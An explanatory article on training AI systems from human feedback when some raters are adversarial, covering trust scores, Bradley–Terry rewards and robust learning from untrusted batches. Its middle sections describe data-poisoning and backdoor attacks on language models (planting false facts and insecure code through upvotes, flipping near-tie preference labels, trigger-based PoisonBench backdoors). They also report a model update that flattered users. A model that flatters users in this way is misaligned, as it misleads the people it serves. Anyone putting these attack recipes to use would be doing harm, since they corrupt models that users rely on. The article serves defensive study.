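# Learning from human feedback when some people are adversarial: trusting users versus trusting examples

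## How machines learn from people's feedback, and where trust comes in

Learning from human feedback means training a machine-learning system on people's judgements. People label examples, rate answers or choose between two answers, and training changes the system so that its outputs fit those judgements better. Chatbot developers rely on this method because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. Judging answers is also far easier for most people than writing a good one, and in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives this as one reason such data works so well.

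Some people who give feedback answer carelessly, and some try to teach the system something false. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to recognise abusive messages, and twenty users each label about ten messages as safe or unsafe, giving about 200 labels. Ten users answer correctly and the other ten give the wrong answer four times out of five, so about 80 of the labels are false. The developer can't tell from a single label whether it is one of them. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses roughly these proportions in SafetyMix, a benchmark that combines real messages with simulated liars.

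The developer can check each label separately and drop those that look wrong. She can also look at each user's ten labels together and decide how much to trust that user. Comparing these approaches requires a few terms. A *source* is any person or account that supplies feedback. A source who uses the product is a *user*, and one who is paid to judge is an *annotator*. An *example* is one item of feedback. A *helper* is a source who answers correctly in good faith, and a *troll* is one who misleads on purpose or doesn't care whether their answers are right. The ten bad users above are *part-time trolls* because a fifth of their answers are correct.

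### Labels, thumbs and choices

A label puts an item into a category. Each training example pairs a message with the label somebody gave it, and these examples are usually used to train a classifier, a program that outputs a probability for each category. Training penalises the classifier when it gives a low probability to the recorded label. If a troll has labelled a threat as safe, training therefore makes the classifier more likely to rate similar threats as safe.

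Each thumbs up or down gives developers a prompt, the system's answer and a single bit of approval. They can train on that bit in two ways. One is to fit a model that predicts the reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with the heart emoji in Meta's chatbot, using a million conversations. It counted every answer without a heart as a negative example, so most of the negative examples are answers that users did not react to. The other way is to train the chatbot directly on the feedback. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method used in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025), labels each thumb +1 or −1 and trains the chatbot to make upvoted answers more probable, and downvoted answers less probable, than they were in a frozen copy of the model.

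In the third form, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The interface may offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced the reply to a plain choice before training. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, so both may be wrong or both fine. This makes false choices harder to catch than false labels. A third person can check whether a threat is safe, but may have no fact to check when two answers say nearly the same thing. Here too, a developer can train the chatbot directly on the pairs or train a reward model first.

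A *reward model* is trained on human feedback to predict, as a number, how highly people would rate a response to a prompt. Developers want one because the next stage, reinforcement learning, needs far more ratings than people can supply. In that stage, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the language model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are rated using reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. An error in the reward model therefore affects every response it scores, including responses to prompts for which people gave no feedback.

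### The Bradley–Terry formula

To turn choices into numbers, developers commonly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose R(A) = 2 and R(B) = 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 will pick A. It predicts about 95 if the difference is 3, and 50 if there is no difference. Adding 5 to both rewards does not change the prediction. The formula is a local approximation to a more complicated process, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that it does not imply that human values are a single number.

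Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate rewards from choices. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which trains the chat characters in Meta's messaging apps, uses the standard penalty, −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)). With the rewards above, the penalty is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. The slope of the penalty determines how far each vote moves the estimate. It is 0.27 for a vote that agrees with the current rewards and 0.73 for a vote that goes against them. So one false vote against a well-supported answer moves the rewards almost three times as far as one true vote for it.

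Even when true votes outnumber false ones, the false ones shrink the fitted difference. If many people vote on the same pair, the fitted difference makes the predicted share of votes match the actual share. If 73% of honest voters prefer A and a fifth of all votes are inverted, A's share falls to 64% and the fitted difference drops from 1 to about 0.57. If half the votes are inverted, the difference is zero and the reward model has learned nothing about the pair.

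The formula has one R for everybody and no term for the person who voted. A split of 64 to 36 could come from honest people who found the two answers close, or from honest people who found A clearly better, plus some liars. The fitted rewards are the same either way. Telling these cases apart takes information from outside the pair, most obviously how the same people voted elsewhere.

### Judging the label, judging the sender

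An *example-level method* determines whether to trust each example without using information about who sent it. A *source-level method* uses all of a source's examples to determine how much to trust that source. Suppose one of the twenty users described earlier labels the message "Nobody would miss you if you left" as safe, but the developer's classifier, which is right on 80% of messages, rates it unsafe. How likely is the user's label to be false?

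Suppose that helpers never err, trolls give false labels 80% of the time, half the users are trolls, and the developer knows all this. A helper's label then conflicts with the classifier only when the classifier is wrong, which happens 20% of the time. A troll's label conflicts with it 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 when the label is false and the classifier is right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 when the label is true and the classifier is wrong). Across all users, 44% of labels conflict with the classifier, and 32% both conflict with it and are false. A conflicting label, judged on its own, is therefore false with probability 32/44, or 73%. If the developer deletes every conflicting label, more than a quarter of the deleted labels will be true.

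Among the user's nine other labels, each further conflict multiplies the odds that the user is a troll by 3.4, and each agreement multiplies them by 0.4.

| Evidence about the disputed label | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|
| The label alone | 73% |
| The label, and 2 conflicts among the user's 9 others | 6% |
| The label, and 6 conflicts among the user's 9 others | 94% |

All three rows have the same message, label and classifier verdict. The sender's record also matters for labels that looked fine. Suppose the classifier had also mistaken the message for a safe one. Judged alone, the label would then have only a 14% chance of being false, and an example-level filter would let it through. If it came from the user with six conflicts among the other nine labels, the chance of it being false would be about one half.

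These figures depend on the developer knowing the rates, but in practice the developer has to estimate them from the same polluted data. They also depend on the classifier's mistakes being unrelated to who is labelling. A helper who mostly labels slang that the classifier gets wrong would end up with a record like a troll's, and a source-level method would then discard ten good labels where an example-level method might have kept a few. The advantage does not come only from these assumptions, though. In most of the settings that Ju and colleagues tested, methods that also used the sender's other examples had the lowest error.

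Many source-level methods summarise a source's record in a *trust score*, a number that estimates how much its feedback should count. The simplest would be the share of a user's labels that match the classifier's. Some methods allow negative scores, which makes sense for yes-or-no questions. A user who is right half the time gives the learner no useful information, but one who is reliably wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one who is right nine times in ten, provided the learner reverses the answers.

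How much a source's record can help depends on how much data each source supplies, how much honest sources differ, and what fraction of sources are adversarial. Qiao and Valiant (2017) set out these quantities in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* for a similar problem, learning what people mean by a mistyped word from millions of phones. Each phone supplies little data, honest people make different typos, and a few owners may want to embarrass the company.

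- ε, the *corrupt share*, is the fraction of sources that an adversary controls. Some authors count examples instead, and the two can differ. In the chatbot case half the sources are trolls, so ε = 0.5, but only 40% of the labels are false.
- k, the *number of examples per source*, is about 10 in the chatbot case. At k = 1 there is no record to consult, and knowing the sender adds nothing to the 73%.
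- η, the *honest spread*, is how far honest sources differ from one another in what they would answer. Qiao and Valiant measure it as the furthest that an honest source's distribution of answers may lie from the true one. If 10% of messages are unsafe and a touchy but honest user would mark 15%, that user is 0.05 away. The chatbot case has η = 0, which no real crowd does.

### Error, carelessness and intent

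People can give wrong labels by mistake, through indifference or on purpose. A single wrong label may look the same in all three cases, but the wrong labels are spread differently over the data.

Honest mistakes are concentrated on hard items. A message can be cruel in meaning without containing any swear words, and good-faith readers will miss some messages like this. These readers also share some biases, and Lambert lists a preference for longer answers and for answers that flatter the reader's own opinions. A source-level method is poorly suited to dealing with a bias that everyone shares, because nobody's record stands out.

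Careless users make errors on all kinds of items because they hardly read them. Each careless answer does less damage on average than a deliberately inverted one. Ju and colleagues include a "lazy troll" who assigns labels at random, and on a two-way question half of those labels are right. A user who answers randomly 80% of the time is therefore wrong on 40% of items, compared with 80% for a user who inverts answers at the same rate.

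Hostile users can do more damage than careless ones because they choose where to be wrong. Suppose three of the twenty users are bad, so ε = 0.15, and one subject, such as a particular religious group, makes up a twentieth of all messages. If the three are careless, they supply one or two random labels on that subject against eight or nine from the honest users, and the classifier learns roughly the right thing. If they are hostile and can pick what they label, they can use all thirty of their labels on that subject, making almost four in five of the labels on it false. The developer may not notice, because only a twentieth of the items in a test on ordinary messages concern that subject, so overall accuracy can fall by five percentage points at most.

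Qiao and Valiant assume nothing about the data from corrupt sources, which may even depend on what the honest sources sent. A guarantee that holds for any such data also covers mistakes and carelessness, whereas a method tested only against random errors may fail against a deliberate attack. Chatbot users have a further advantage over annotators because they write the prompts and so influence which answers are put to a vote. Hilel and colleagues used this advantage to plant invented facts in a model through votes alone.

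### What developers do with users' feedback now

According to Lambert, professional annotators still generate the preference data for the most popular language models, and some companies use ordinary users' choices only to evaluate models. But several developers have described training on users' reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, using an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and did not blame trolls.

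OpenAI still collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, giving either one allows the company to train on the whole conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, uses feedback much faster. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' responses into reward signals and releasing a new version of the model as often as every five hours, after automatic tests for regressions.

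The two Meta teams treat the reliability of users differently. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, so they made annotators' comparisons the primary reward. They kept only two user signals, a thumbs up and whether the person kept chatting within ten minutes, and used them just to select training samples. Han and colleagues included the heart reaction in the reward itself. The most aggressive version of their model earned 28% more hearts, but it also began saying goodbye for no reason, since people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial", yet they left the adversarial examples in the training set and relied on a separate safety reward to offset them.

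Two features of this data make source-level trust harder than in the case of the twenty users. The first is that each user leaves few reactions, so k is small. About 0.1% of messages in Han and colleagues' data received a heart, so a user who reacted at the average rate would leave only about ten hearts in 10,000 messages. Annotators judge for hours at a time and have much longer records.

Privacy rules can also make it harder to track how trustworthy each user is. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* tells consumers that the company may train on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, but first de-links it from their user ID and does not combine it with their other conversations. This protects users but removes the most direct way to group one person's ratings. A developer could still compute a trust score before cutting the link, or keep a pseudonym that groups ratings without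 identifying anyone, though Anthropic's page mentions neither.

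## What a hostile source can do

A developer deciding whom to trust needs a threat model, which is a written description of the attack she expects. It should cover what hostile sources control, what they want, how often they lie, whether they work together and whether they know the defence.

### Five questions about the attacker

What a hostile source can do depends on what it controls. An annotator who receives messages to label controls only the labels. A user who writes a message and then labels it controls both, and can supply any number of false examples about one subject. A user who rates a chatbot's answers controls the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the answer.

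An attacker may want to do general damage or make one particular change. A vandal may invert every label, which lowers the classifier's accuracy on ordinary messages enough for the developer to notice. A harasser may only want the classifier to pass insults aimed at one journalist. As with the religious group in the earlier example, this would barely affect the results of a test on ordinary messages, and the developer can't write a special test for every possible victim.

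A source can also lie all the time or only sometimes. In the chatbot case, the developer's classifier is right 80% of the time, so a user who gives false labels at a rate q will conflict with it at a rate of 0.2 + 0.6q. Over ten labels, that means an average of two conflicts for a helper, eight for a constant liar and 3.2 for someone who lies a fifth of the time. About a third of helpers will have three or more conflicts by chance, so ten labels are barely enough to tell a helper from an occasional liar. The occasional liar is harder to detect but plants only two false labels on average, instead of ten.

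Trolls who work together can outvote honest people on the items they pick. Suppose three of the twenty users are trolls, and each of forty messages gets five labels. If the developer assigns messages at random, all three trolls will label the same message less than once on average. If the trolls can choose their messages and agree on the same ten, they supply three of the five labels on each and win all ten majority votes. One person with three accounts can do the same, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

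Finally, the harm an attacker can do depends on whether he knows the defence. Suppose the developer trusts users whose labels match her classifier's. A troll who knows this can copy the classifier's verdict every time. He then has no conflicts with the classifier, while an average helper has two in ten, so the developer trusts him more than she trusts the honest users. Only about two of his ten labels are false, but those are the two the classifier got wrong, where the developer most needed a correct answer.

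### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early public case of users getting a system to produce output its makers did not intend. The company unveiled it on Wednesday 23 March 2016, and by Friday its head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" (eWeek, *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*).

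That account answers three of the five questions. The users controlled what they wrote to Tay, they wanted it to post offensive replies, and they acted together. It doesn't show how much Tay had learned from them. eWeek reports that Tay first parroted users and later generated offensive posts of its own, and a bot can parrot people without any training. Tay is therefore weak evidence about *feedback poisoning*, which means sending false feedback to change what a model learns, and experiments provide better evidence.

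### Planting a false claim through ratings alone

Hilel and colleagues study an attacker who, like an ordinary chatbot user, can only write prompts and upvote or downvote the responses. The attacker wants the model to tell other people something false, for example that an invented animal exists. He can't add that answer to the training data himself, so he writes a prompt under which the model may give either the false answer or a normal one, then upvotes the false answer and downvotes the normal one. Training on these ratings makes the false answer more likely, and some of the effect carries over to plain questions about the same subject.

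The attack works best when the model is about equally likely to give the true answer or the false one. In a simplified case with only two possible answers, suppose the false one appears with probability p. The attacker can upvote it only when it appears, and each upvote raises its log-odds by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The average increase per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. It seems easy to get a model close to one half. GPT-5 gave the planted answer 43% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, gave it 47% of the time. Hilel and colleagues only prompted GPT-5 and did not train it on the resulting ratings.

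Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, was trained on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them poisoned. On two-option questions, it chose a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time before this training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question the attacker expected other users to ask. Its score on a short general-knowledge test stayed around 60%, so a developer watching that score would have seen nothing wrong.

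Adding more honest users gave little protection. In a second experiment, the attacker planted false financial headlines. The model chose these 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones. Hilel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned ratings and much less on their share. They suggest this is because the poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ratings concern other subjects and push it in unrelated directions. Honest votes can offset false votes on the same pair of answers, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, but no honest user had voted on these headlines.

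These success rates come from questions with two options, but people usually ask chatbots open questions, and on those the attack mostly failed. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the headlines. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The obstacle seems to be the attacker's lack of control over the text. When Hilel and colleagues put the false answers directly into the training data as replies to plain questions, 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000 were enough to make the model repeat the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers.

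Insecure code was the exception. After the attacker upvoted code that skipped a standard security check, the model left the check out of 60% of its open-ended solutions, again with 200 poisoned examples. Hilel and colleagues think that ratings can reinforce a behavior the model already has more easily than they can teach it a new fact. If so, ordinary users can most easily attack a model by reinforcing its existing bad behavior.

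The experiments used small models, and the honest feedback came from a ready-made dataset. No simulated user saw the false claim and voted it down, though real users probably would if the claim were about a well-known company. The main results come from one training method, KTO.

Hilel and colleagues tested no source-level or example-level defences. Their training examples don't include account names, so the 200 poisoned ratings could represent one busy user or 200 users with one rating each. Users in Meta's heart data reacted to about one message in a thousand, and at that rate an ordinary user would need about 200,000 messages to leave 200 ratings. A developer could therefore spot a single account that left 200 ratings in a week by volume alone. Counting at most ten ratings per account would force the attacker to open twenty accounts.

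### False choices between two answers

An earlier paper by Wang, Wu and colleagues, *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023), also known as RLHFPoison, studied a different kind of attacker, an annotator who can't write prompts or answers and can only report the wrong preference. The annotator tries to make the chatbot's answers longer, which raises costs where developers charge by length.

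The attack, called RankPoison, starts from pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. It keeps those whose answers a clean reward model scores almost equally, then flips the labels of the pairs with the largest difference in length. Keeping only near-ties hides the attack, because flipping a label changes the Bradley–Terry penalty by exactly the difference between the two rewards. In the earlier example with rewards of 2 and 1, the penalty rose from 0.31 to 1.31. When the rewards differ by 0.1, the penalty changes by only 0.1, so a filter for surprising labels can barely detect the flip.

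Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset, trained a reward model on the altered data, and used it to train a 7B model. The 7B model's answers were longer than those of a model trained with unaltered labels on 73% of test prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (word pieces). Flipping the same number of labels at random, among pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, gave longer answers on 57% of prompts. The reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%. The attack failed with 1% of labels flipped and needed at least 3%.

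Both figures somewhat overstate what a real annotator could do. RankPoison searches the whole dataset of about 330,000 comparisons for the best ones to flip, whereas a real annotator sees only the pairs in their own queue. It also needs a clean reward model, which Wang and colleagues admit is hard to get. An annotator with neither the full dataset nor a clean reward model could still pick the longer answer whenever two are close in quality. Many honest annotators also favour long answers, so this attack would be difficult to catch with source-level trust as well.

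*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker with much more control over the data, who edits both the prompt and the preferred answer in 3% of the pairs in a preference dataset. Each edited prompt ends with a fixed phrase, the trigger, and each edited answer mentions a chosen company or political topic. The attacker wants the trained model to mention this target when a user types the trigger and to behave normally otherwise. In tests on 21 models, the share of answers naming the target when the trigger was present rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the least resistant. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others.

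In a second attack, Fu and colleagues used the trigger to lower one quality of the answers by reversing the preferences in 5% of pairs. Helpfulness dropped by 21% to 58%, but honesty by less than 12%. They also tried this kind of attack on one 7B model with several training methods, including rDPO, which is designed to handle noisy preference labels. The average drop was 28.6% with rDPO and 30.0% with the standard method. On this one model, rDPO gave almost no protection against deliberately chosen errors.

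Neither paper reports how many people it would take to supply the false data. Their 3% and 5% figures are shares of corrupt examples, not of sources.

### Attacks on direct preference optimisation

The standard method in *PoisonBench* was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves. It uses the same Bradley–Terry penalty, with the reward of an answer y to a prompt x replaced by

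R(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the chatbot, and β is a constant that the developer sets. Researchers call training on a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand offline RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and they include DPO in this category.

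Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out how many labels an attacker has to flip to steer a model to a particular target. The attacker knows the whole dataset and the training method but can't add data. They analyse log-linear models, in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

In such a model, flipping a given label always has the same effect on the direction of training, whatever the model has learned so far. In the earlier voting example, a true vote for A pulled the rewards one way with strength 0.27, and a false vote pulled them the other way with strength 0.73. Replacing the true vote with the false one therefore changes the pull by 0.27 + 0.73 = 1, and the two strengths add up to 1 for any pair of rewards. Because the effect of each flip is fixed, the attacker needs to find a set of flips whose combined effect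 cancels the pull of the honest data at his target.

If that pull has length G and each flip contributes an arrow no longer than 2β, the attacker needs at least G / (2β) flips, or 50 when β = 0.1 and G = 10. He may need many more, or the attack may be impossible, because he can only use comparisons already in the dataset. Even deciding whether any set of flips will work is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method for all cases. Yang and colleagues offer two approximate methods, as well as tests that can show when no attack with a given number of flips can succeed.

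The formula also helps with the dispute over whether the number of false examples matters or their share. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that an attacker who adds new pairs to a dataset needs a number proportional to its size. This seems to contradict the experiment with the false headlines, but both results can hold because G measures how strongly honest data resist one particular target. Honest comparisons that bear on the attacker's subject increase G, and those about other subjects add little. The whole dataset therefore resists an attempt to change the model's behaviour in general, but almost none of it resists a planted claim that nobody else has rated, however large the dataset is.

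Experiments with DPO on real language models have given mixed results. Hilel and colleagues state in their 2026 abstract that their attack persists under DPO as well as KTO. But with the same data, their figures for DPO are 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones, far below the 51–65% for KTO. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted the *PoisonBench* procedure to two models, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The models learned to prefer the poisoned answers, but this preference carried over only partly to what they wrote. One possible reason is that DPO trains the gap in likelihood between two answers. A model can widen that gap by making the rejected answer less likely, and the preferred one may remain too unlikely to appear.

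An attacker who controls only ratings or labels can shift what a model prefers, but less easily what it writes. In *PoisonBench*, attacks had the highest success rates when the attacker also wrote part of the text.

### A threat description for the twenty-user chatbot

The developer from the first example can now fill in her own description. The table's middle column shows her case as it stands, assuming she hands out the messages herself. The right-hand column gives a harder case for each question, and she may face some of these without the others.

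| Question | The twenty users | A harder case |
|---|---|---|
| What do sources control? | Only the labels; the developer assigns messages at random | Users write or choose the messages they label |
| What do the trolls want? | General damage to the classifier | A classifier that passes abuse of one group |
| How often do they lie? | Four times in five | One time in five, or only on one subject |
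| Do they act together? | No, each troll lies independently | They pick the same messages, or are one person |
| Do they know the defence? | No, they lie at the same rate whatever she does | They copy the classifier's verdict to earn trust |

The developer should add the three quantities introduced earlier, ε = 0.5, k = 10 and η = 0. Half the sources is a large corrupt share, but the trolls weaken their attack by telling the truth a fifth of the time. As a result, 60% of the labels used to train the classifier are still correct. If the same ten trolls lied every time, exactly half the labels would be false. The developer would then have two groups of ten users, each internally consistent but contradicting the other, and she couldn't tell from the labels alone which group was honest.

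## How much it helps to know who sent each label

Qiao and Valiant's problem of learning from untrusted batches gives a way to measure what a developer gains by knowing who sent each answer. The learner has to estimate the true distribution of answers from batches of k answers, one batch per source. Up to a share ε of the sources are corrupt, and each honest source draws its answers from a distribution within η of the true one. The learner knows which answers came from the same source but not which sources are honest.

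Qiao and Valiant proved that a learner that knows who sent each answer can reduce its error to the order of η + ε/√k, where k is the number of answers per source. A learner that ignores the sender can't get its error below the order of η + ε, however many answers it collects. With a hundred answers per source, knowing the sender therefore shrinks the adversary's part of the error roughly tenfold.

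They also proved that no method can guarantee an error below 2η + ε/√(2k), even with unlimited sources and computing time. This error is summed over all possible answers, so on a yes-or-no question it counts every mistake twice. An estimate five points too low on approval is also five points too high on disapproval. For approval alone, the bound is η + ε/(2√(2k)), the form Jain and Orlitsky (2020) use in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*.

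### A hundred trolls among a thousand users

Suppose 1,000 users each rate 100 of a chatbot's answers, and honest users approve of 60% of them. A hundred users are trolls who vote everything down, so ε = 0.1. For now, assume honest users all have the same taste, so η = 0. The share of thumbs up in the pooled data is 0.9 × 60% = 54%, six points too low.

The developer can instead calculate each user's approval rate and take the median. Most honest users' rates fall between 50% and 70%, varying by chance because each user casts only a hundred votes, and every troll's rate is 0%. The trolls fill the bottom hundred places in the ranking, so the median falls at the honest user ranked 400th from the bottom out of 900. That user's rate is 59%, so the trolls move the estimate by one point instead of six.

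With only one rating per user, this method fails. The developer sees about 540 thumbs up and 460 thumbs down, as she would from an honest population with 54% approval. She can't tell which way the trolls voted. If they had voted everything up, honest approval would be 440 out of 900, or 49%. Every rate from 49% to 60% fits the data, so even a guess in the middle may be 5.6 points off. The range would be the same with a million users giving one rating each. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) likewise note in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* that an error of order ε is unavoidable with one rating per user (k = 1).

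Trolls who expect the developer to check each user's record won't vote everything down. If they give a thumbs up 55% of the time, no individual troll stands out, because nearly one honest user in five has a rate that low by chance. But the pooled mean is then 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 55% = 59.5%, so the trolls lower it by only half a point, compared with six points if they voted everything down.

If the trolls voted at 50%, they would shift the pooled mean by a full point, but their effect would also be visible in the number of users with few thumbs up. About 78 users would have 50 thumbs up or fewer, compared with about 42 in an honest population with the same overall approval. For trolls at 55%, the corresponding numbers are 42 and 34, a difference that chance could plausibly produce. Qiao and Valiant's method makes a similar comparison. It counts how many users gave no thumbs up, one, two and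 so on up to k, then looks for an honest approval rate that explains all but a small share of these counts, without having to decide which users are trolls.

### Where the square root comes from

A troll's bias becomes easier to detect as he casts more votes. If he casts k votes and lowers his approval rate by α, his total shifts by αk votes, while chance shifts an honest user's total by about √k/2. Over 100 votes, a bias of five percentage points and chance each shift the total by about five votes. Over 10,000 votes, the bias shifts it by 500 votes and chance by only about 50. A troll who wants to stay hidden therefore has to keep α to around 1/√k. If a share ε of users do this, they move the average by around ε/√k.

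Qiao and Valiant's proof treats this as a problem of telling two distributions apart. Suppose a user approves either 60% or 55% of the time, both equally likely, and a developer has to guess which. She can guess right 52.5% of the time from one vote, 69% from a hundred and 95% from a thousand. As long as the gap between two approval rates is small, the gap between the distributions of complete records of k votes is about √k times larger. An adversary who controls a share ε of the sources can make one honest population look like another only if their complete records differ by about ε or less, so their approval rates can differ by only about ε/√k.

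The lower bound follows from the same argument. In the example, honest populations at 60% and at 58.6% send such similar records that trolls making up a tenth of all users could make the two datasets identical. Whatever the developer estimates, she will be at least 0.7 points off in one of the two cases. Qiao and Valiant's formula gives a smaller figure, 0.35 points, because it has to hold for every ε and k. Apart from rounding to whole votes, the median's worst error here is also about 0.7 points, so no other method could guarantee a smaller error.

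| Ratings per user (k) | Error of the pooled mean if a tenth of users vote everything down | Smallest error any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 6 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 6 points | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 0.2 points |

The right-hand column is for an unlimited number of users who all have the same taste. Ten ratings each cut the guaranteed error by more than half. After that, the developer needs four times as many ratings per user to halve it again. Adding users reduces only the error due to chance, which is already below 0.2 points with 1,000 users and 100 ratings each. So if the developer can collect 100,000 ratings and expects a fixed share of trolls, she should ask 1,000 people for 100 ratings each rather than 100,000 people for one.

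### When honest users differ

Real users' tastes differ. Suppose the true approval rate is 60% and η = 0.03, so an honest user's own rate may be anywhere from 57% to 63%. Qiao and Valiant allow for the worst case, in which all the honest users differ from the true rate in the same direction. The developer might then see a thousand records consistent with a rate of 57%, and she could not tell from them that the true rate is 60%. Longer records would only make her more certain of 57%, which is why increasing k does not reduce the η in the bound.

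That case is pessimistic if honest differences mostly cancel out, but even then those differences make trolls harder to identify. Suppose honest users' rates scatter evenly around 60% with a standard deviation of five points. With 10,000 ratings from each user, trolls making up a tenth of users could still cause an error of about 0.7 points, ten times as much as if all honest users had the same rate. The developer would know every user's rate almost exactly, but she couldn't tell whether a user at 55% was a troll or just hard to please. If she discounts all such users, she also discounts honest minorities.

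### Faster methods

Qiao and Valiant's method needs only one set of counts for a yes-or-no question, but for a question with many possible answers it needs a set for every group of answers. For example, twenty possible meanings of a mistyped word form about a million groups. Their proof also requires ε below 1/900.

*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gave the first method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The method provably works for ε up to 0.4, with an error within a factor of about √log(1/ε) of the best possible. It searches for a group of answers on which the sources vary more than they would by chance. In the approval example, trolls who vote everything down raise the variance of users' rates to about 14 times what chance would produce, while trolls with a rate of 55% raise it by only 9%.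 With one rating per user, the mean alone determines the variance, so there is never any excess variance to find.

Once the method finds an excess, it deletes sources at random until little of the excess is left. It does not delete sources near the median, and the chance of deleting any other source rises with the square of its distance from the median. Jain and Orlitsky showed that each deleted source is adversarial with a probability of at least 95%, provided there are enough honest sources to behave as statistics predicts.

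In tests on simulated data, typically with 200 possible answers and 1,000 answers per source, the method ran in a fraction of a second on a laptop. At lower corrupt shares, its error was almost the same as that of an oracle that knew which sources were adversarial, and it stayed accurate at ε = 0.49. The most damaging adversaries were at an intermediate distance from the truth, like the trolls in the approval example, because those farther away were easy to detect and those closer did little harm.

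The proven guarantees are much weaker than these results. For a yes-or-no question, Qiao and Valiant's proof limits the error to 3η + 60ε/√k, and the second term is smaller than ε only when k is above 3,600. Jain and Orlitsky's analysis uses a threshold so cautious that, at ε = 0.1 and k = 100, their method would overlook any user within 68 points of the median, including the trolls who vote everything down. Jain and Orlitsky chose the settings for their experiments by simulation instead. The theorems reliably describe how the error shrinks as records get longer, but they don't give a developer a useful bound on the error for users with ten or a hundred ratings.

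Both methods need more sources as the number of possible answers grows. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2020) gives a method that needs fewer sources when the distribution has a simple known shape, such as one with only a few peaks. The number of sources then grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of possible answers. The method also gives each source a weight, which is a trust score, and lowers it step by step if the source skews the result.

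All these methods need to know which answers came from the same person, but their output doesn't have to expose anyone. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) combines untrusted batches with a privacy guarantee that covers everything one person has sent. Its target error for the robust part is on the order of ε√(log(1/ε)/k), the same as Jain and Orlitsky's. This approach would suit a developer who can still group ratings by person during training, but not one who has already unlinked ratings from accounts.

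### From approval rates to classifiers

A developer who wants to recognise abuse has to predict the labels of new messages, which is harder than estimating a single rate. In 2020, Jain and Orlitsky extended the theory to yes-or-no classifiers. If there are enough sources for the classifier's complexity, the adversary adds on the order of ε√(log(1/ε)/k) to the error of the best available classifier. Their general proof shows only that a suitable method exists, but they give a fast one for very simple classifiers, which split a line into intervals.

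*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) covers a wider range of learning problems. If fewer than half the sources are corrupt, its method typically has an excess error of about 1/√(hk) + ε/√k, where h is the number of honest sources, k is the number of examples from each source, and ε is the fraction of sources that are corrupt. The first term is the error from learning on all the honest data alone, and the second is the error the adversary adds.

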